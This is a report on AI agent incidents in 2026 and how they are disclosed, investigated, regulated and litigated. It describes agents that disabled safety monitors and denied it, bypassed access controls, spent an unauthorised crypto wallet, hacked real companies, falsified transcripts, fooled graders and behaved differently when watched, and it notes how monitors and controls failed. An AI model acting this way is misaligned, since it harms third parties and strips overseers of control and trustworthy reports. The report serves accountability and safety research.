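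MIT researchers use language models to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity of harm, which makes thousands of reports easier to compare (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). But a model working from a news story cannot identify a cause that the journalist never learned. Root-cause percentages calculated this way would largely reflect how companies and journalists explained the failures.

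### Incidents that developers disclosed

Developers have better evidence, because they can record an agent's actions and much of its written reasoning. METR collected 44 incidents for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, and describes them in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Eighteen came from its own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

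METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A Claude model then ranked the incidents within each level. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

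These numbers don't measure what share of failures come from misalignment, because METR included only agents that acted clearly against a user's intention, which excludes accidents such as deleting the wrong file. The collection is more useful for learning what misaligned agents were trying to do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is good evidence for the alignment view's account of reward hacking, but little evidence that today's agents already seek power for themselves.

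OpenAI had published 19 cases on its disclosure page by 16 October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most dated from May or June. In one, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after bypassing the site's access controls. The model repeatedly wrote doubts about whether this was ethical, then carried on. The AI grader did not consistently penalise the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. If those scores were used in training, they could have reinforced the behaviour, as rewards for workarounds did before the break-in.

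In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. Its reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission, but concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". People sometimes use the same excuse for taking other people's property. A spending restriction would have blocked the payment, and better training might have kept the model from acting on that excuse.

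OpenAI responded to these and other incidents with both security and alignment measures. It strengthened its security controls, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved how it graded their behaviour, and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation.

Two more cases followed in October, during internal coding jobs. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that one agent had switched off security alerts after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat system. Another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then denied removing it. OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

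The alerts could have been a misunderstanding of "don't send messages", and copying code can accidentally leave something out. The false denial is more worrying, but the agent could also have been mistaken about what it had done. Denying agents permission to change the systems that monitor them is an ordinary control that would help in each case. The incidents also suggest that METR's finding that no agent in the earlier collection had effectively disabled a monitor may already be out of date.

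### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

A developer can have detailed records of an incident and still change its view of the cause. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

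Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it was fairly reasonable for the models to believe what they had been told. It was also encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped when it realised its target was real.

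In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It attributed the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness in pursuing a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site programmers install code from. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then reasoned that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

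Anthropic tested whether the model attacked because it wrongly believed the internet was not real, by restarting it from points in the transcript with altered evidence. If the false belief had caused the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less common. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

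The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. That model knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer statement of the permitted targets might therefore have prevented this incident, but probably not the one on PyPI. The repeated runs also made the research model's decision to stop less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of them.

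Anthropic still believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented all the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the misconfiguration and rejected the idea that a model had decided to break out. This is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment, since the open connection let the models reach real companies and biased reasoning led one of them to keep going.

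The misalignment also weakened one of the conventional controls. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, one type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic could not identify a single cause in training. Biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined, which suggests that those runs did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The difference is encouraging, but the newer models took such actions only after stating,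 correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic disclosed further cases in October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported that some of the sites belonged to governments. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had come to see such behaviour as misalignment, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which it could do much sooner than retrain a model.

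### Whether more autonomous agents fail differently

If the alignment view is right, learned goals should explain a larger share of incidents as agents work for longer with less supervision. The seven most clearly described cases seem to fit this prediction.

| Case | Setting | Control that would have helped | Sign that the agent recognised a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Everyday work with a user | Separate development database | Uncertain, though it had explicit instructions |
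| Kiro | Everyday work with an engineer | Narrower permissions or a second approval | None reported |
| OpenClaw | Everyday work with a user | No permission to delete | Uncertain, because it lost the instruction |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking test | No internet connection | Recognised a real company but assumed it was a permitted target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking test | No internet connection | Wrote that the attack would be wrong if real |
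| OpenAI, hospital data | Automatically graded research task | No live internet access | Questioned whether its actions were ethical |
| OpenAI, wallet | Test | Restriction on spending | Questioned whether it had permission |

The agents in the last four cases all noticed a possible limit and continued, while evidence that the agents in the first three did so is unclear or absent. Anthropic's agents also worked for 10 to 34 hours per run without step-by-step direction. But the developers in those four cases had the agents' written reasoning and searched it for misalignment, whereas the public evidence about the everyday cases is mainly screenshots and company statements. Better records could therefore entirely explain the apparent effect of autonomy.

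A fair test would give the same model the same permissions on jobs of different lengths, then count how often it tried to get past a limit it had recognised. Researchers would also need to keep difficulty constant, because an apparent effect of independence might come from getting stuck on hard tasks.

### Missing totals and selective disclosure

The number of incidents also means little without the number of times agents worked safely. Monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found that it circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of its responses, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings. An agent may produce hundreds of responses in one job. If the rate were exactly 0.01 per cent and circumventions were independent, a job with 500 responses would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because circumventions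 are likely to cluster in a few difficult jobs.

Anthropic's first review gives a very different rate. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But the 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, and a model with no connection could not have attacked a real company. To measure the danger of an open connection, Anthropic would have to divide by the number of runs that actually had one. It would also have to include runs its first search missed, since a later search found a fourth incident from January.

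Collections made by users have the opposite problem, because people often post a conversation when something strange happened in it. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, which found 698 credible cases (about 0.4 per cent) that looked like scheming or something close to it. The number of cases rose about fivefold in six months, faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour. Some of that growth may reflect more people using agents for longer jobs, rather than each agent being more likely to misbehave.

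Companies also choose what to disclose. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but only after a news report exposed the incident. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had considered the case similar to others it had already shared, and it admitted that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Three of the four cases that OpenAI added in October had gone unnoticed until August or September. Its cases may therefore be concentrated in May and June partly because of where its staff searched after the break-in.

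Companies that disclose more can therefore look worse. Anthropic's published safety assessments supplied 21 of METR's 44 incidents, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more than others. METR also warned that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents. One of its researchers, standing in for an AI model inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning, so a model that reasons in writing would have had much more trouble doing the same.

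The companies that assign causes to these failures have an interest in the answer, but they do not always benefit from the same explanation. Amazon sells Kiro, so blaming one engineer's permissions protects its product. Klonick and Khlaaf would expect an AI laboratory to blame a powerful model rather than poor security. In July, Anthropic instead emphasised a misconfiguration it shared with an outside partner, then in September it accepted more blame for its models. Its later explanation is more credible because it came from experiments that could have supported the earlier one.

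## Incident reporting and independent investigation

Outsiders know about most of these failures because a company chose to disclose them. If accountability is not to depend on that choice, someone has to detect a failure, report it outside the company, find out why it happened and force a change. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' message board in late May, but the public heard nothing until the agents had attacked another company.

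Detecting incidents depends mainly on developers' own monitoring, which has gaps. In October, METR reported that a three-week test by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. Governments would struggle to do this monitoring themselves, but they can decide what a developer must do once it notices a problem.

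### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to measure the size of the network, but a bug made the program overload the machines it reached. The program stopped about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those on the internet. Administrators at universities and at NASA, most of them strangers to one another, worked out a defence overnight.

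Carnegie Mellon University's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) was officially announced five weeks later, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). It began with four part-time workers, some of whom knew nothing about security. There was no working international network of such teams until about 2005. The essay cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who argue that trust was the main obstacle. The people who stopped the worm could telephone colleagues they knew, but that stopped working as the internet became commercial. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no team to call.

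The comparison fits best in the days after the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing whose agents had attacked it, although its records contained the address of an OpenAI service. A response team with contacts at every AI company might have traced the agents sooner.

The comparison holds less well for finding causes. Researchers at MIT and Berkeley had copies of the worm and could take it apart that same night. Usually only the developer has a copy of an unreleased model, and the model's behaviour comes from numbers set in training, which nobody can read like a program. CERT also could not force software companies to repair anything. AI incident reporting may develop faster than CERT's network did, though, because those teams cooperated voluntarily, and a law could require a handful of AI companies to report.

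### The reporting rules in December 2026

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require reports, and members of the US Congress have proposed another.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Use and testing inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers of the most capable models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Partly covered; large developers also send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
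| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Developers of the most capable models | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours | Partly covered; the definition leaves out deception in tests designed to provoke it |
| EU AI Act (in force for these models) | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Doubtful before a model goes on the market |
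| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Companies that offer a system built with over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Large unintended harms, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, and loss of control | 15 days after becoming aware | Leaves out structured testing; unclear for unreleased models |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the break-in was arguably not reportable under the state laws. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially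 higher risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation found that the agents had tried to fool the scorer and had learned to falsify their own transcripts. These findings strengthen the argument that deception occurred, though the condition about catastrophic risk remains hard to meet. They also illustrate Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that a company may need the results of an investigation to know whether the law requires it to report.

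The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which is close to the definition of misalignment. Anthropic took from July to September to decide whether its own incidents fitted that description, but the bill would give companies only 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Read literally, the definition might also cover every coding agent that rewrites a test to make it pass, in which case the Department of Homeland Security would receive far more reports than it could study.

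Arnold and Llerena propose reporting triggers that people can recognise more quickly, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced hacking ability or a security failure. A message board that agents had built in a package service would qualify, regardless of the agents' goals. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet and OpenAI staff were beginning to notice. If a 15-day deadline had started then, OpenAI's report would have been due on 10 June, a month before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials, though someone would still have had to act on it. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to demand details.

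Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). But the bill might not cover the break-in, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI was running a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The printed draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

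The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which combines incident reporting with independent audits and continuing risk assessments.

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, warned that Europe's rules might not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed. A few of the agents ran on a public product, so the Act could apply to them but not to the rest.

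### The gap over internal use

Helen Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, calls the use of unreleased models inside AI companies an enormous blind spot in policy. Toner directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She notes that the White House has in effect begun to require safety tests before a company releases a leading model. Those tests protect customers, but a company may use the model internally for months first, often with fewer safeguards, and its agents can harm people who are not customers.

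She compares AI companies with laboratories that handle dangerous germs and plants that handle toxic chemicals, where governments oversee the work inside as well as the product. She would start by running the existing release tests on each company's best internal model regularly, perhaps every quarter. Later, governments might place regulators inside AI companies, like the "resident examiners" who have offices in the largest American banks.

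Quarterly tests would probably not have prevented the break-in. The agents' first note appeared on 12 May and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, so the episode could have fallen between two tests. Running more tests of hacking ability would also create more chances for one to go wrong in the same way. A resident examiner who saw the security alerts as they arrived would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in.

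California's summaries of internal risk fill part of the gap, but Arnold and Llerena see two weaknesses in such rules. If the law sets no minimum standard for a risk assessment, a company can avoid awkward findings by assessing less thoroughly. Some state laws also restrict the agency that receives the assessments from sharing them, even though the federal government handles most threats to national security. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, which would make them less afraid that a disclosure will later help a plaintiff.

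### What aviation investigators can do

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates whether or not the airline agrees. It can subpoena evidence and it publishes its conclusions, and operators must preserve wreckage and records. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a similar body for serious AI incidents. They say that, as far as they know, everyone who has examined the OpenAI case did so with the company's consent.

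Flying has become far safer since the Board was founded. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Investigations cannot be credited with all of this 39-fold improvement, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved. The effect of investigations is hard to separate from these other changes because no comparable group of airlines went without them.

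After TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB traced the explosion to vapour in a fuel tank. That December it recommended changes to keep such vapour from igniting, but only the Federal Aviation Administration could order them, and it issued its rule in 2008. Although good investigators with full legal access had found the danger quickly, the repair took more than eleven years to become compulsory.

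Aviation also learns from near misses. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected their confidential reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports within ten days. US law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about cause out of civil trials. A similar rule for AI would make companies more willing to talk to investigators, but victims could not use the investigators' conclusions in court, and few could afford to establish the cause themselves.

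The comparison with aviation fails in one important respect, because an AI model, unlike an aircraft, can react to being investigated. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August study by the research group Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but changed who they seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious and to reason at greater length when the user seemed to be an employee of an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes it harder for investigators to tell when a model is behaving differently for them. A flight recorder also works independently of the pilot, whereas some of OpenAI's agents had found a way to falsify the transcripts that investigators later read.

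Unlike crash investigators, investigators of AI incidents who have access to the model can replay an incident with a single fact changed, as Anthropic did.

Delay also matters more in AI than in aviation. An airliner design may fly for thirty years, so a finding that takes two years still protects passengers. But a developer may replace an AI model within months, after which the finding is useful mainly if it concerns something the next model will share, such as the company's security or training methods.

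### An investigation that reaches into training

METR published its proposal on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or closely review inquiries into the worst ones. The researchers would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

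To answer these questions, the investigators would need to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see what changes. Suppose a model breaks out of a sandbox in 40 of 100 reruns of an incident. If the developer retrains it without the tasks that had rewarded workarounds and the new version breaks out in only 10, those tasks probably caused much of the behaviour. If it still breaks out in 40, the investigators have to look for another cause.

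Investigating the cause of an AI incident is alignment research done for accountability. A regulator checking whether a company has fixed the cause needs the same methods as a scientist studying where a model's goals come from. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work "model forensics" and argues that a bad action does not by itself prove misalignment. When researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. An investigation could therefore find either that a model was misaligned or that it was not, and a company that blamed its model would have to produce evidence.

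Methods for finding the causes of AI failures may not be ready for independent investigations. Anthropic had complete access to its own models and training records and still could not identify a single cause of its models' biased reasoning. METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and retraining a leading model just to test one explanation would be expensive. Wider access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

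Companies can also refuse. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the August inquiry. A critic of the alignment view would also object that asking about a model's "motives" could lead the public to overlook who left the sandbox open. That objection is weaker if the inquiry also examines the safeguards and staff decisions, as METR proposes.

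### Auditors the company does not choose

Heidy Khlaaf objected that OpenAI had chosen its own investigators. In an interview quoted on the AI Now Institute's website, she said the company had sidelined "very basic engineering practices and accountability". Her criticisms suggest a need for compulsory audits by people the company neither selects nor controls. Such auditors could check isolation, permissions, monitoring and the handling of warnings without a theory of any model's goals. At OpenAI, they could have asked why sandboxes meant to be separate shared an internet-connected service.

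The best evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from companies comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

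The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the choice of auditor mattered by itself. It also depended on repeat measurements. An inspector can sample the same chimney twice, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. Some parts of an AI audit, such as checking whether a sandbox can reach the internet, would be similar to sampling a chimney. Judging whether a model will try to leave the sandbox would be much less similar.

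AI companies currently decide whether to accept outside scrutiny. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing an audit. OpenAI has separately invited staff from four research organisations to act as "embedded assessors". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

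Requiring audits would not produce the auditors to do them. Illinois requires an audit of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. He also said that auditors need access to staff above all, because even a million documents can be useless.

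Auditors who work closely with a company's staff may come to share their outlook. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called placing auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Regulators could rotate auditors between companies, but so few people are qualified that regulators might soon run out of replacements.

An audit limited to security would miss what most concerns people who hold the alignment view. A company with good sandboxes could pass even if its training was teaching the next model to look for ways out of them. An inquiry limited to training would miss security failures such as the open connection, without which Anthropic's models could not have reached real companies.

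### Who can order a change

Neither METR nor an independent auditor can make a company act on a finding. A body modelled on the NTSB could not either, unless Congress gave it more power than the NTSB has. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking SB 53, for example by failing to report an incident, but a developer that reports an incident does not thereby have to fix the cause.

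The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a covered incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, which would also help later investigators. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would soon ruin a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, but a company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to disobey for a while.

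The bill lists only measures that restrict the use of a system, not changes to how a developer trains it. An order could stop a dangerous model within hours but leave the company free to train another the same way. Until Congress passes this bill or a stronger one, anyone in the United States who wants to force an AI company to change after an incident will mostly have to sue.

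## What court cases have shown so far

Courts have decided very little about who pays when an AI system causes harm. In the clearest decision, an airline had to pay about C$812 in a case about its chatbot. The larger cases have either settled or barely begun, so most of their claims are still allegations.

| Case | Stage in early December 2026 | What a court or tribunal has decided |
|---|---|---|
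| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Finished in February 2024 | The airline had to pay for its chatbot's false statement |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Settled in January 2026 | Most of the claims could go ahead, but nothing about fault |
| Raine v. OpenAI and related suits | Pending | How to manage the cases together, but nothing about fault |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Pending | Nothing yet about fault |
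| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology v. OpenAI | Pending | Nothing yet about fault |
| California v. OpenAI | Pending | Nothing yet about fault |

### A chatbot that misled a customer

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, set out elsewhere on the site, did not allow claims after the journey, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without reasonable care to someone who relies on it.

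Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. His decision did not depend on why the chatbot was wrong or how it had been trained. The chatbot seemed to be gone from the site by the time newspapers reported the decision.

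Critics such as Gravestein fear that companies will shift blame to their machines. In this case a company tried to and failed, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also made its mistake while answering customers for the company, whereas OpenAI's agents were not speaking to anyone on the company's behalf when they entered Hugging Face's servers.

### Teenagers and chatbots

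Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on an app made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), her main allegation was that personalised chatbot content contributed to his decision to end his life.

The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether the law would let the case continue. In May 2025 Conway let most of it continue. She was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026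 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the app was defective or contributed to the death.

Conway's distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to behavior that a model learned in training. If training leads a model to keep agreeing with a distressed teenager, the company designed the training, but the harm comes through the model's words. The settlement left open whether such behavior counts as design or expression, and many later suits depend on the answer.

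Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son's suicide. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help him write a note (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim under strict product liability and negligence that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people about it. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

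In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), records that OpenAI supported coordination and that Adam's father opposed it. More suits have followed, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October.

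Brennan would call much of this behaviour misalignment, because a model that learned to please its raters may agree with a user's delusions. The plaintiffs' lawyers call it a defective design. A jury could accept both descriptions and would still have to decide, on the negligence claims, what OpenAI should have foreseen. OpenAI has already raised foreseeability as a defence in another case, in which a woman sued it over a mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company answered that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

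Both companies changed their products while these cases were pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. That month California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions (Bloomberg Law, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). In November 2025 Character Technologies barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations.

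The timing suggests the suits had some effect, but the companies faced other pressures in the same months. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and California passed a law on them in October. Meta, which was not a defendant in either case, also announced parental controls for its AI characters that month.

### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Attorney General James Uthmeier also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability might influence decisions that a fine on the company would not. Uthmeier has also opened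 a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026).

Eight more states sued in October. They claim that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults, for example by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Florida has since brought the behaviour of OpenAI's agents into its case. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, citing AI systems that had hacked other organisations' servers and entered government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge. The injunction would bar OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and from letting minors use ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Unlike damages, it would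 take effect before any further harm. But a Florida judge would have to decide which guardrails are adequate for a company based in San Francisco.

### California v. OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, this time over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two bodies of state law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against something that endangers the community at large, such as a factory that pollutes a river.

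Bonta's deception claim alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies. This may be the easier claim to prove, because the state has to show that the assurances were likely to deceive people but not that anyone could have foreseen the break-in. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it did not run its automated monitors on the evaluations involved. The outcome will depend heavily on the exact wording of the assurances and whether customers would have thought they covered internal tests.

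The nuisance claim is harder because the agents attacked one company, while a public nuisance has to affect a community. Bonta replies that the danger continues and that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. He says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published only 19 cases a month earlier. However, Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that press coverage did not explain what these incidents were, so it is unclear how many resembled the break-in.

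American courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint makers liable for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it knowing it was hazardous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids. The paint case suggests California's claim will depend heavily on what OpenAI knew.

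California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models, impose civil penalties and, as Boone reports, make the company give up any profits from its risky practices. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted each of 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million customers who had read a misleading assurance. The profits may be hard to identify, since OpenAI never sold the research model that most of the agents ran on.

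### How misalignment becomes evidence of fault

Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue machines, but his argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" depends on the models being misaligned. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could hack into computers and often took "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks. He says OpenAI then removed the safeguards it uses in public products and tested the models in an environment with exploitable flaws. He argues that, given what it knew, OpenAI should have expected an escape.

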